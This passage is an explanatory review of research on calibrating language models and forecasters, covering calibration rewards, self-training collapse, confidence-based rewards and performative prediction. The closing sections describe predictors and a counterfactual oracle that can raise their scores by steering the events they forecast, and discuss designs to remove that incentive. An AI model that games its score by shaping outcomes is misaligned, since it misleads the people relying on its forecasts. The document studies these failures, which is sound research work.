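Equal weights give high thresholds more influence, so overconfidence is penalised more than underconfidence. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, stating 90% lowers the expected reward by 0.13 and stating 50% lowers it by 0.05. With the Brier penalty, either error lowers it by 0.04. Tan and colleagues found that trained models were mostly biased in the direction expected from these penalties. Developers could therefore choose a reward that favours caution, but this may reduce accuracy. On easy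 questions from DeepMath, a collection of mathematics problems, accuracy was 33% with equal weights and 53% with a reward for right answers only. The equal-weight reward gives no incentive to answer wrongly, so the lower accuracy must have come from the training process.

### Whether accuracy and calibration conflict

Ma and colleagues argue that rewarding calibration interferes with learning to reason. Training adjusts a model in small steps along a gradient, the direction in which its objective improves fastest. They prove that when a model is overconfident and its right answers tend to have higher confidence, the gradients for accuracy and calibration point partly in opposite directions. Lowering the average confidence to improve calibration makes high-confidence responses rarer, and those are more often right.

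For example, suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time with a confidence of 0.9, and a wrong one 40% of the time with a confidence of 0.7. Its average confidence is 0.82. If it switches 10 percentage points of its responses from the right answer to the wrong one, its average confidence falls to 0.80. This is closer to the original accuracy of 60%, but accuracy has also fallen to 50%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy has grown from 22 to 30 points. The proof treats accuracy as fixed when it calculates the calibration gradient, so it leaves out the fall in accuracy. A model that states its confidence can also change the stated confidence without changing its answers.

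The two claims are therefore consistent. Damani and colleagues prove that the best possible model under their reward is both accurate and calibrated. Ma and colleagues' proof is about the direction of a training step while the model is still overconfident. Training could interfere with accuracy along the way even though accuracy and calibration are compatible at the optimum.

To avoid this, Ma and colleagues reward the reasoning and the confidence separately. The reward for a correct answer applies only to the reasoning and answer tokens. The reward for the confidence tokens depends on how close the stated confidence is to a mixture of the share of correct answers among eight attempts at the question and whether this attempt was correct.

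| Training of Qwen3-8B | Accuracy on five mathematics tests | ECE of stated confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward for right answers | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| Damani and colleagues' reward | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| Separate rewards | 60.8% | 0.128 |

The separate rewards were better mainly in accuracy. The model trained for right answers reached 60.4% when it didn't have to state a confidence, so asking for one alone seems to have lowered its accuracy by 3 points. Damani and colleagues' reward lowered it by only another 0.9. Removing the separation from Ma and colleagues' method lowered accuracy to 57.3% and raised the ECE to 0.258, which is the best evidence that separation helps.

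Damani and colleagues' results are less favourable to separating the training for accuracy and calibration. They took a model already trained for right answers and applied the Brier penalty only to its analysis and confidence. On HotpotQA, this model was as accurate as one trained with the combined reward, but its ECE was 0.08 rather than 0.03. The comparison with Ma and colleagues' method is not exact, because they trained answers and confidence at the same time. Damani and colleagues also saw no real loss of accuracy on mathematics, with 72.7% for the combined reward and 72.9% for the ordinary one. Whether accuracy and calibration conflict seems to depend on the task and the details of training, and separation is sensible where accuracy does fall.

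Tan and colleagues object that Ma and colleagues' confidence reward is not a proper score because it uses the absolute distance from the target. For example, if a model is right 70% of the time and the target is the average of that rate and the answer's correctness (1 or 0), the target is 0.85 after a right answer and 0.35 after a wrong one. Stating 0.85 every time gives the smallest average distance, so the model has an incentive to overstate its confidence. However, the measured ECE was no worse than with the Brier penalty. Using a squared distance would remove the incentive and still allow the separation.

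### Confidence in one's own answers

A model's confidence in an answer also depends on whether the answer is presented as its own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave their six post-trained models a question and one of its possible answers, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The answer appeared either in the user's message or as the model's earlier reply. Average confidence was higher for answers presented as the model's own, by 16 percentage points when measured by the probability of "true", 18 points for stated percentages and 27 points for verbal phrases.

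For stated percentages, the effect was 1.5 points in Llama 3.1 (70B) but 35 points in Qwen3 (30B). The answers were identical, so the difference can't come from what the models knew about the subject. An evaluator can copy a model's answer into a new user message before asking for its confidence. This needs no retraining, and it lowered the ECE by 0.10 to 0.26 on average, depending on the method.

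Those gains may overstate the benefit in ordinary use. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about all four options for each question, so three quarters of the answers were wrong, and anything that lowered confidence would have helped. A model's own answers are right much more often. The change in wording would still help a model that is overconfident about them, but it could make a well-calibrated one too cautious.

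### Current models and memorised questions

The experiments with calibration rewards used models with at most about 8 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the developers' reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, though they describe their review as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases. The forecasting results in the previous section cover newer models, but a model that is calibrated about future events after searching the web may not be calibrated about facts it recalls from training.

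Memorised questions can make any calibration figure from a public test too high or too low. Leaked outcomes can do the same in a forecasting backtest. Suppose a model assigns 95% confidence to every answer and is right on 60% of new questions, so its true ECE is 0.35. If 40% of the test questions were in its training text and it gets all of those right, its measured accuracy is 76% and its measured ECE is 0.19.

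Comparisons between versions of one model are safer than the absolute figures because the versions share the same pretraining, but post-training data can also contain test questions. Newer questions are less likely to have appeared in the training data, but they may differ in difficulty. In Ma and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B, before they trained it further, had an ECE of 0.53 on a 2024 mathematics competition and 0.67 on the 2025 one. Either memorisation of the older problems or a harder 2025 exam could explain the difference.

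## A model trained on its own answers

The reinforcement learning in the previous section relied on correct answers from outside the model. Developers can avoid collecting such answers by fine-tuning a language model on answers it wrote itself. This training uses no real outcomes, unlike retraining a hospital score on treated patients, whose outcomes are real even though the score's alerts may have altered them. After many rounds, self-training can end in model collapse, where rare content disappears from the model's output and its performance eventually falls. Many proposed remedies target overconfidence as the cause, but their designers judged them mainly by accuracy and similar measures. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) measured how self-training and its remedies affect confidence.

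### Five rounds of self-training

Sumit and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, answer 3,000 trivia questions once each, then fine-tuned it on all its answers, right or wrong. The new model answered the same questions, and they repeated the process for five rounds. They tested every version on 600 separate multiple-choice questions, measuring its confidence by the probabilities it assigned to the answer letters.

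The original model was right on 57% of the test questions with an average confidence of 96%. Its confidence could hardly rise further, and anything that lowered it would improve the ECE. Sumit and colleagues therefore calibrated the original model first. They fitted a temperature, about 10.5 on average, on half of the test questions and applied it to the later models. Any gap between the later models' confidence and accuracy on the other half measures how far self-training has moved the model from a calibrated start.

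| | Original model | After five rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 0.573 | 0.567 |
| AUROC | 0.711 | 0.704 |
| Confidence minus accuracy, at the original temperature | near 0 | +0.049 |
| Accuracy on the most confident fifth of answers | 0.867 | 0.800 |

The final figures are averages over three runs with different random seeds. The changes in accuracy and AUROC are small enough to be chance, but confidence rose by a similar amount in all three runs. The most confident fifth contains only 120 answers, of which about 104 were right at the start and 96 at the end. That difference alone is weak evidence, but average precision, which gives extra weight to the most confident answers, also fell in every run by more than chance would explain. AUROC weights all pairs of answers equally, so it can change little even when the most confident answers become less accurate.

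The practical harm was modest. After five rounds, the ECE was 0.090 with the original temperature and 0.089 with a new one fitted on labelled answers. On half of the 600 questions, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of roughly 0.06 by chance alone, so small differences in these figures mean little.

### Why training on exact samples changes nothing on average

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's parameters to raise the log probability of each training answer. Let p(y) be the model's probability for answer y, and let ∇ stand for the gradient with respect to the parameters. If the training answers are exact samples from the model's own distribution, the average gradient is

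Σ p(y) ∇ log p(y) = Σ p(y) × ∇p(y)/p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities always sum to 1, whatever the parameters are, so the gradient of their sum is zero.

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 0.7 and answer B a probability of 0.3. Training on A raises the log-odds of A in proportion to 0.3, and training on B lowers them in proportion to 0.7. The model produces A more often, but each B changes the log-odds more, so the expected change is proportional to 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.

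The same calculation shows that exact self-training can't repair miscalibration, because the correct answer doesn't appear in the calculation. If A is right only half the time, the average update is still zero, so training doesn't push the probability from 0.7 towards 0.5. Dawid's rain forecaster would likewise learn nothing about the weather by drawing imaginary wet and dry days from her own probabilities.

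The result covers only the average update at the model's current parameters. Training on a finite set of random answers will still change the model, but will not systematically raise its confidence. The rise in confidence must therefore come from how the loop departed from exact self-training.

### What raised the confidence

Sumit and colleagues identify two departures. Their loop used top-p sampling, a common setting that keeps the most likely next tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 95% and discards the rest. If one token has a probability of 96%, the sampler always chooses it. Training then keeps raising that probability, because the 4% of samples that would have lowered it never appear. A single token reached the 95% cut-off at 73% of the steps in the original model's answers and at 90% after five rounds, because the model had become more confident.

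The loop also fitted each answer twice. The first pass changed the model, but the second reused the old answer instead of drawing a new one. With enough passes, the model would assign nearly all its probability to whichever answer it drew. On 100 questions like the one above, that answer would be A on about 70 and B on about 30. The average probability of A would still be 0.7, but every individual probability would be close to 0 or 1.

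To track this, Sumit and colleagues measured the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities on the answers it generated. Entropy is zero when the model is certain and higher when the probability is more spread out.

| Training loop | Entropy kept per round | Entropy left after four rounds | Runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two passes, top-p sampling (standard) | 79.5% | 40% | 3 |
| Two passes, exact sampling | 85.6% | 54% | 1 |
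| Two passes over half the answers, top-p sampling | 88.1% | 60% | 3 |
| One pass, top-p sampling | 94.4% | 79% | 3 |
| One pass, exact sampling | 100.3% | 101% | 1 |

In the standard loop, entropy fell from 0.293 to 0.117 nats (entropy measured with natural logarithms). For a choice between two tokens, that is like going from probabilities of 91.5% and 8.5% to 97.5% and 2.5%. With one pass and exact sampling, entropy went from 0.292 to 0.296 over four rounds, as the zero-gradient argument predicts.

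Sumit and colleagues attribute most of the sharpening to repetition, but using one pass instead of two also halves the amount of training. A fairer comparison is between one pass over all the answers and two passes over half of them, which take the same number of training steps. Entropy fell by 6% per round with one pass and 12% with two. By this comparison, repetition and top-p sampling each add about six percentage points to the entropy loss per round, though the run with exact sampling and two passes had only one seed.

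The model did not stay calibrated on the test, even though its entropy held steady. After five rounds of single-pass training on exact samples, its multiple-choice confidence was 7.3 points below its accuracy. The zero-gradient argument applies to the trivia answers used in training and guarantees nothing about a different kind of question.

### Remedies for confidence and for discrimination

Sumit and colleagues then changed one part of the standard loop at a time and ran each version three times. Accuracy stayed between 56% and 57% in all the versions below.

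| Training | AUROC | Confidence minus accuracy | ECE, original temperature | ECE, entropy matching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard loop | 0.704 | +0.049 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| One pass | 0.727 | −0.017 | 0.091 | 0.080 |
| Truncated loss | 0.714 | −0.019 | 0.092 | 0.088 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.715 | 0.000 | 0.080 | 0.083 |
| Focal loss | 0.742 | −0.132 | 0.147 | 0.094 |
| Two exact samples per question | 0.742 | −0.069 | 0.112 | 0.089 |
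| Half reference answers | 0.720 | −0.190 | 0.192 | 0.074 |

Training for a single pass, truncating the loss and adding an entropy bonus each kept confidence within two points of accuracy. The truncated loss ignores tokens to which the model already gives a probability above 0.9, and the entropy bonus rewards the model for spreading its probability more evenly. None of the three raised AUROC by more than chance could explain, but single-pass training prevented the loss of average precision and uses less compute than the standard loop.

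The focal loss and training on two samples per question improved discrimination but left the model underconfident. The focal loss multiplies each token's log loss by a power of 1 − p, so tokens that already have a high probability count for less. It isn't a proper scoring rule. When the power is 1, the loss for a token that is correct 90% of the time is lowest at a probability of about 0.77. The two sampled answers to a question sometimes differ, and training on both spreads the probability between them.

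The gains in AUROC are about 0.04, and Sumit and colleagues didn't correct their significance tests for multiple comparisons. They also couldn't show that the focal loss did better than training less, since two passes over half the answers reached an AUROC of 0.721.

The standard defence against collapse is to replace half of the model's answers with reference answers, which brings in outside information. Here it mostly lowered the model's confidence. It reduced the raw ECE by 0.072, so it would have looked like a success without the initial calibration. With that calibration, the model ended up 19 points underconfident.

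Selecting answers by the model's own confidence had the opposite effect. When Sumit and colleagues trained the model only on the more confident half of its answers, its confidence ended 4.6 points above its accuracy, compared with 0.3 points below when they used a random half. They ran this test only once, but the direction is expected because the selected answers are those with the least uncertainty.

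### Entropy matching

The last column of the table uses a correction called entropy matching, which sets the temperature so that the new model's average entropy on the test questions equals that of the calibrated original. The calculation uses only predicted probabilities, so it needs no labels after the first round.

Suppose the original model is calibrated and gives its top answer 80% confidence in a choice between two. Self-training then doubles the log-odds, which raises the confidence to 94%. A temperature of 2 restores the original entropy and the 80% confidence. If accuracy is still 80%, the model is calibrated again. If accuracy has dropped to 70%, entropy matching leaves the model 10 points overconfident. If further training has raised accuracy to 90%, entropy matching makes the model 10 points underconfident.

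Entropy matching therefore assumes that the model should be as uncertain now as it was at the start. That was nearly true in these experiments because accuracy hardly changed. In all but one of the versions tested, the ECE was within 0.010 of the ECE from a temperature refitted on labels. The method also did well in the versions with large shifts, which are the real test. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained only on reference answers, it lowered the ECE from 0.247 to 0.057, compared with 0.059 using labels, though this was a single run. Combined with the focal loss, it gave an ECE of 0.094 and kept the better discrimination.

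The idea comes from Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*. They corrected post-trained models by choosing the temperature that brought their probabilities closest to those of the pretrained version, which is usually better calibrated. This failed when the two models preferred different answers. Suppose a question has four options, the pretrained model gives A 50% and B 20%, and the post-trained model prefers B. The post-trained model gives B more than 25% at any finite temperature, so it gets closest to 20% at an infinite temperature, where every option gets 25%. Questions like this one pushed the chosen temperature too high and made the model underconfident.

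Luo and colleagues therefore fit the temperature only on questions where the models agree. For the post-trained Gemma 3 (12B) on MMLU, this lowered the ECE from 0.237 to 0.086, slightly better than the 0.098 from temperature scaling with labels. Their method and that of Sumit and colleagues both borrow the calibration of an earlier model, which came from external data. Sumit and colleagues obtained it from labelled test questions, while the pretrained models acquired it from the text they learned to predict.

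### When to recalibrate

A model can also revise its answers without any change to its parameters. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) repeatedly prompted two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to criticise and revise their answers to MMLU questions. They report that overconfidence grew over the rounds and that answers given with high confidence became less accurate.

Huang and colleagues compared recalibrating once before the revisions, after every round, and once at the end. In the abstract they recommend recalibrating after every round, but in the results and conclusion they favour a single correction at the end, which gave the lowest ECE. For Llama 2, the other two schedules gave a higher ECE than no recalibration. The researchers suggest that later revisions undo an earlier correction by shifting the model's confidence, much as the original temperature became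 outdated in the self-training loop.

Sumit and colleagues' success with a new temperature in every round doesn't contradict this, because they used the temperature only to read the model's confidence and trained the next model on uncorrected answers. Huang and colleagues instead fed the recalibrated answers into the next round of revision. Their evidence is also weaker, because Llama 2's ECE stayed below 0.7 while the other model's was even higher. An overconfident model with an ECE near 0.7 is right at most about 30% of the time, barely better than guessing among four options.

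### Learning from a second opinion of its own

A model's stated confidence can differ from the probability it gives to "true" when asked whether its answer is right. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (Hedna, Strich and colleagues, 2026) uses that probability to correct the stated confidence while the model is in use. The method, SECL, also asks about alternative answers and compares the results, because models tend to call any proposed answer true. A frozen copy of the original model supplies these judgments, so updating the model can't change the target it is trained to match.

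SECL corrects the model's confidence in small steps. If the model states 90% and the frozen copy's judgment is 30%, SECL caps the difference at 15 points and lowers the stated confidence by half of that, for a target of 82.5%. It updates only in bursts, when a change in the model's entropy suggests a new kind of question. Hedna and colleagues tested it on 2,000 questions covering mathematics, general knowledge, science and common misconceptions.

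| Model | ECE before | ECE after | ECE after, topics reversed | AUROC before and after | Brier score after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 0.170 | 0.050 | 0.068 | 0.510, 0.587 | 0.241 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.225 | 0.083 | 0.189 | 0.684, 0.643 | 0.222 |
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 0.256 | 0.056 | 0.149 | 0.558, 0.548 | 0.254 |
| Phi 3.5 Mini | 0.251 | 0.110 | 0.173 | 0.600, 0.521 | 0.251 |

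These are cuts in ECE of 56% to 78%, but the cuts were only 16% to 60% with the topics in reverse order. AUROC fell for three of the four models. The corrected Brier scores of Gemma and Phi were slightly worse than the 0.25 from always stating 50%. SECL seems to have fixed the overall level of confidence for these models, but their confidence still isn't much use for telling right answers from wrong ones.

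How well the correction works depends on the second signal. When Hedna and colleagues replaced that signal with the share of ten repeated answers that agreed, Llama 3.2's ECE rose to 0.432, far worse than before any correction. On Qwen 2.5 (3B), the "true" signal was worse calibrated than the stated confidence, and SECL brought no improvement. They chose their four models because the signal was better on them, and chose the settings that gave the best results in their own tests. Both choices require knowing which answers were right, although the updates themselves use no labels.

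### Rewarding a model for its own confidence

*Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's confidence as the reward. The model writes ten answers to each question, and the method ranks them by the average gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens. Training then favours the answers with larger gaps.

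| Model and test | Accuracy before and after | ECE before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B), GSM8K mathematics | 53.7%, 58.6% | 0.429, 0.419 |
| Gemma 2 (2B), GSM8K mathematics | 85.6%, 88.1% | 0.122, 0.125 |
| Gemma 2 (2B), ARC Easy science | 97.0%, 97.0% | 0.161, 0.051 |

Calibration improved greatly on ARC Easy because most of Gemma's calibration error there was underconfidence, which a reward for confidence would reduce. Gemma was right 97% of the time, so overconfidence can have contributed at most 0.03 to its ECE of 0.161. On GSM8K, Qwen's accuracy rose by five points but its ECE fell by only one, which suggests that its confidence rose too. The method, which van Niekerk and colleagues present as restoring calibration, can do so reliably only where confidence was too low or where accuracy rises faster than confidence.

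*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) analyses a wider family of such rewards, including rewards for matching the model's own majority answer, and shows that all of them concentrate probability on answers the model already favours.

Suppose each question has two possible answers and the model gives one of them 60% of the time. If this favoured answer is right on 70 of 100 questions, the model's accuracy starts at 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54%. Training on the majority answer raises accuracy to 70%, but it raises confidence to 100%. If the favoured answer is right on only 40 questions, the same training lowers accuracy from 48% to 40% and still raises confidence to 100%. In He and colleagues' experiments, performance rose and then fell with every such method, although training on small sets of questions avoided the collapse.

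In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) traced the collapse to wrong majority answers. In three Qwen3 models trained on mathematics, majority answers became less accurate before performance dropped sharply. Excluding the wrong majority answers from training kept the models stable, but identifying them requires knowing the correct answers. The researchers then developed a method that obtains correct answers for only 20% of the training questions, choosing those where a correct answer should change the reward most. This method came much closer than majority voting alone to the performance of training with all the correct answers.

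### What only outcomes can reveal

A model's outputs can show that its confidence has risen since an earlier version, or that two of its judgments conflict, but not whether the earlier version was right. Suppose two models give the same answers with the same probabilities to the same questions, but the facts differ, so that one is right 80% of the time and the other 60%. Any correction computed from the outputs alone will be the same for both, so it can't calibrate both. A single model can have this problem over time if its answers stay the same while the facts change, for example when someone breaks a sporting record after its training ends.

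Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train models to be consistent across related answers, and they count calibration as one kind of consistency. They note, though, that a model can't compute whether its answers are correct without an external source of truth. They also warn that a model can pass a consistency test with useless answers, for instance by becoming so cautious that it never contradicts itself.

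An external source can be an automatic check instead of a person. A model can substitute its proposed solution back into an equation, and a program it writes can be run against a test. Early results from He and colleagues suggest that rewards based on such checks keep improving a model without the collapse. The checks work because their result depends on arithmetic or on running the program, not on the probability the model gave its answer. A trivia answer can't be checked this way without a reliable record of the fact.

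For such questions, a developer has to compare a sample of answers with the facts. At an accuracy of 57%, checking 100 answers gives a standard error of five percentage points, as large as the whole rise in confidence over Sumit and colleagues' five rounds. Checking 600 answers reduces the error to two points. The developer can use entropy to detect a rise in confidence without labels, but can detect a fall in accuracy while confidence stays the same only by checking answers.

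## Predictors whose published answers change events

A published forecast can change the event it predicts simply because enough people read it. For example, depositors who read a forecast that their bank will suffer a run may withdraw their money and cause one. Hospital scores also affect outcomes, but through the doctors who act on them, while a language model's answer to a trivia question doesn't change the right answer. When a forecast can change the event, there may be several calibrated forecasts of it, or none.

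### Several calibrated answers to one question

Let f(p) be the chance of the event once the forecaster has announced p. The announcement is calibrated if

f(p) = p.

A value with this property is called a fixed point of f. A forecaster's announcement doesn't affect tomorrow's rain, so f is constant and its only fixed point is the actual chance of rain.

Suppose the chance of a bank run is 5% if the announced probability is below 30%, and 90% otherwise. Announcements of 5% and 90% are then both calibrated. An evaluator who looks at 100 announcements of 90% and sees about 90 runs will find them calibrated, although announcing 5% instead would have prevented about 85 of those runs.

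Some versions of f have no fixed point, as with the organ failure score and Oakes's rain. A continuous f always has at least one, because its graph starts at or above the diagonal and ends at or below it. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give a continuous version of the bank run:

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

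Its fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%.

### How a good score can destroy calibration

The Brier score is proper only if the report doesn't affect the outcome. Suppose backers prefer crowdfunding campaigns they expect to succeed, so that a campaign with a published forecast p succeeds with probability f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p. The only calibrated forecast is then 0.5.

| Announced chance | Chance after the announcement | Expected Brier score |
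| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.2375 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.2375 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The calibrated forecast has the worst expected score of any forecast, including those not in the table. The expected score is (p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)), as calculated in the first section, but now the forecast changes the second term too. Announcing 1 instead of 0.5 adds 0.04 to the first term but subtracts 0.09 from the second, because the announcement makes success more likely. A forecaster who wants the best score will therefore announce 0 or 1 and be wrong by 20 percentage points.

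In Oesterheld and colleagues' bank-run example, the forecaster gets the best expected Brier score, 0.054, by announcing that a run is certain. A run then happens 95% of the time. Announcing 10% would be calibrated, but its expected score is worse, at 0.09.

Weaker influence causes smaller errors. *Performative Prediction* gives the example of a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. With one choice of numbers, the chance of heads is 0.6 + 0.2p, where p is the forecast probability of heads. The calibrated forecast is 75%, but the best-scoring forecast is 83%, which makes heads come up 77% of the time. Overstating the chance by almost seven points improves the expected score from 0.1875 to 0.1833, where lower is better.

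Setting the derivative of the expected score to zero shows how large the error is. If the best-scoring forecast lies strictly between 0 and 1, it satisfies

p − f(p) = f′(p) × (p − 0.5),

where f′(p) is the slope of f, or how much the chance changes per unit of change in the forecast. The two sides can both be zero only if the forecast has no influence at that point or happens to equal 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a more general version. For any smooth, strictly proper scoring rule, if f is drawn at random from a reasonably varied family of smooth functions, the probability that a best-scoring forecast strictly inside the range is calibrated is zero.

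They also simulated forecasts over five outcomes with 948 randomly generated linear influences. The best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities, measured as the straight-line distance between the two lists of five numbers. The simulated influences were often strong, so we can't use this result to estimate the size of errors in real forecasts.

### Scoring rules that resist steering

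For yes-or-no events, a different scoring rule can make the error as small as we like if we know an upper limit on the slope of f. Oesterheld and colleagues use a rule whose penalty for misreporting grows exponentially with the forecast. This replaces the factor (p − 0.5) in the equation above with a constant 1/k, where k sets how fast the penalty grows. If the slope is at most 0.6, choosing k = 60 keeps the error within one percentage point.

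The same small misreport is then penalized about 22,000 times as heavily near a forecast of 2/3 as near 1/2. Training a model this way would give it a strong incentive to report some probabilities accurately and almost no incentive for others. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every scoring rule with this kind of guarantee has stakes that vary exponentially. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small if we know only a limit on the forecast's influence.

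Even a rule that keeps forecasts nearly calibrated can favour one fixed point over another. The Brier score favours the fixed point with the more predictable outcome, whatever that outcome is. In the simpler bank-run example, announcing 5% has an expected score of 0.0475, which is better than the 0.09 for announcing 90%. If a high announcement caused a run 97% of the time, the calibrated announcement of 97% would have an expected score of 0.029, and the forecaster would score better by causing the run.

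### Calibration on the outcomes that follow publication

People who read a forecast usually want to know what will happen after it is published. A driver who hears that a road will be congested needs to know how busy it will be once other drivers have heard the same thing. This is the main argument for judging a forecast by the outcomes that follow its publication. Oesterheld and colleagues add that if the published probability p and the resulting probability f(p) can be far apart, readers can't draw any useful conclusion from p.

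*Performative Prediction* calls a model performatively stable if, on the data its use produces, no other model has a lower expected loss. Retraining it on that data would therefore leave it unchanged. For a single forecast under the Brier score, stability means that the published probability p equals the event's probability after publication (f(p) = p).

A developer can look for a stable forecast by publishing a forecast, recording how often the event happens, publishing that frequency as the next forecast, and repeating. In the crowdfunding example, a starting forecast of 0.9 is followed by 0.74, 0.64 and 0.59, and the sequence approaches 0.5. Each step reduces the remaining distance by 40%, because the slope of f is 0.6. But if drivers avoid a road so strongly that the chance of congestion is 1 − p, retraining from a forecast of 0.9 alternates between 0.1 and 0.9 and never reaches the calibrated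 forecast of 0.5.

*Performative Prediction* proves that retraining converges to a stable model under three conditions.

- The loss is smooth, so its slope changes gradually as the model changes.
- The loss is strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount.
- A small change to the model causes a sufficiently small change in the data.

If any of these fails, retraining may not converge.

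The paper also shows that stable models and best-scoring models lie close together when the loss is strongly convex and neither the loss nor the data changes too abruptly. The distance between them depends on how strongly the predictions influence the data. In the coin example, the two forecasts are 75% and 83%. In the crowdfunding example, the stable forecast is 0.5 and the best-scoring forecasts are 0 and 1, which are as far from 0.5 as a forecast can be.

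Retraining also doesn't choose well among fixed points. In the simpler bank-run example, a first announcement of 25% leads to 5%, while one of 35% leads to 90%. In Oesterheld and colleagues' version, retraining moves a forecast of 59% down towards 10% and a forecast of 61% up towards 90%. Oesterheld and colleagues see an advantage in this, because each update treats the latest outcomes as fixed and so doesn't reward the forecaster for changing them. But a forecaster that happens to start too high can still end up publishing the figure that causes runs.

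### Whether a calibrated forecast is always possible

Long before machine learning, economists argued about whether a forecast could stay accurate once it was published. According to Perdomo, Oskar Morgenstern claimed in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible because publishing them could make them false. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, used fixed-point theorems to prove that calibrated public forecasts exist, but they did not show how to find them.

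Perdomo gives a method that works even if f is discontinuous. The outcomes must lie in a bounded range, and the way they depend on forecasts must stay the same over time. The forecasts may affect the outcomes but not the facts on which the forecasts are based. A school that predicts graduation from past grades meets this last condition, since a forecast can't change a grade that a student already has. A bank may not meet it if applicants rearrange their finances to get a better credit score.

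The method starts with an algorithm that keeps its record calibrated on any sequence of outcomes, much like the bookkeeping forecaster in the rain section. The developer publishes the algorithm's forecasts for n cases and saves the rule the algorithm used for each. For every later case, the final predictor applies one of the saved rules, chosen at random.

This predictor is nearly calibrated on any chosen list of tests. Each test is a staking rule like the gambler's in the section on image classifiers, and the predictor passes if the rule earns almost nothing on average. For ten tests whose stakes change continuously with the forecast, Perdomo's bound implies with 95% confidence that average earnings are at most 0.04 after 100,000 published forecasts. The actual error may be much smaller, but the bound guarantees little for someone who forecasts only a few bank runs a year.

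Random choice is necessary because some versions of f have no fixed point. Suppose the event's chance is one percentage point above any forecast up to 50%, and one point below any higher forecast. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and a slightly higher forecast will be right on average. As with the learning forecaster on Oakes's rain, only a test that distinguishes a forecast of exactly 50% from slightly higher ones will detect an error.

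Perdomo uses the same example to show that calibration isn't enough. The random forecaster's expected squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible here. If she announced 0 instead, the event would happen only 1% of the time, and her expected squared error would fall to 0.01. Perdomo concludes that good predictors should use their influence to steer events.

If announcing a probability of 1 makes an event almost certain and announcing 0 makes it almost impossible, both announcements score equally well on squared error. When the event is a bank run, the difference between them matters far more than the score. Perdomo notes that a developer can choose a loss that rewards desirable outcomes instead of accuracy, but the system then selects announcements for their effects, so readers can't assume that its figures are its best estimates.

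### Scoring only the answers that nobody read

Another way to remove the incentive to steer is to score forecasts only on outcomes they couldn't have affected. Stuart Armstrong proposed such a design, the counterfactual oracle, where an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions.

After the oracle produces an answer, a random device that the oracle can't influence determines whether people see it. The developer scores only the withheld answers, comparing them with what happened. The oracle therefore can't improve its score by changing the world through its published answers. Because the scored forecasts have no influence, the Brier score is proper again, and the oracle does best by reporting the actual chance.

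Random withholding also avoids the validation gap that arises when an evaluator discards treated patients, because the withheld forecasts are a random sample of all forecasts.

But the sample may be small. To check a forecast of 70% to within three percentage points with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs about 900 withheld cases, since

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 900) ≈ 0.03.

If the device withholds 1% of the answers, she needs about 90,000 forecasts near 70%. Withholding 10% would reduce this to 9,000, but one in ten people who asked would get no answer. Checking the whole range of forecasts takes several times as many. The design is plausible for a service that makes many similar forecasts a day, but it is of little use for elections or wars.

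A more basic objection is that the answer describes a world in which nobody read it. Suppose the chance of a bank run is 10% if the oracle publishes nothing. The oracle will output 10%, but the chance will fall to 5% once people read that figure. If the chance without an announcement is 40%, the oracle will output 40%, and publishing that figure will raise the chance to 90%. The oracle can cause one run after another while remaining perfectly calibrated on the cases where its answer was withheld. It has no incentive either to cause runs or to avoid them.

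Labelling the figure "the chance if nobody had seen this forecast" would keep it from misleading readers. They would still have to work out how everyone else will react to the forecast, which is often the hardest part of the problem.

The oracle may also have some effect on the outcomes of withheld cases. If depositors expect a forecast every Monday, its absence might alarm them. Earlier published answers could also have changed the situation, for example by making depositors nervous about banks in general. The oracle could then improve its later scores by publishing answers now that make later withheld cases easier to predict. To remove that incentive, the developer has to train it to optimize only its score on the current question, and the scoring rule alone doesn't guarantee that this training will succeed.

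### A predictor with no stake in what happens

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose removing the incentive during training instead. Their predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and nothing in training rewards or penalises it for the effects of its answers. Developers also may not choose between two versions by comparing their performance after release. They may add later observations of the answers' effects to the dataset for a new training run, but only as ordinary records.

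The training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a broad set of starting beliefs and the data. Before training, a separate process marks each record as an observed fact or as something someone said. A newspaper's claim that a bank is insolvent would enter the data as the fact that the newspaper made the claim. The predictor then has to estimate whether the claim is true instead of learning to repeat it.

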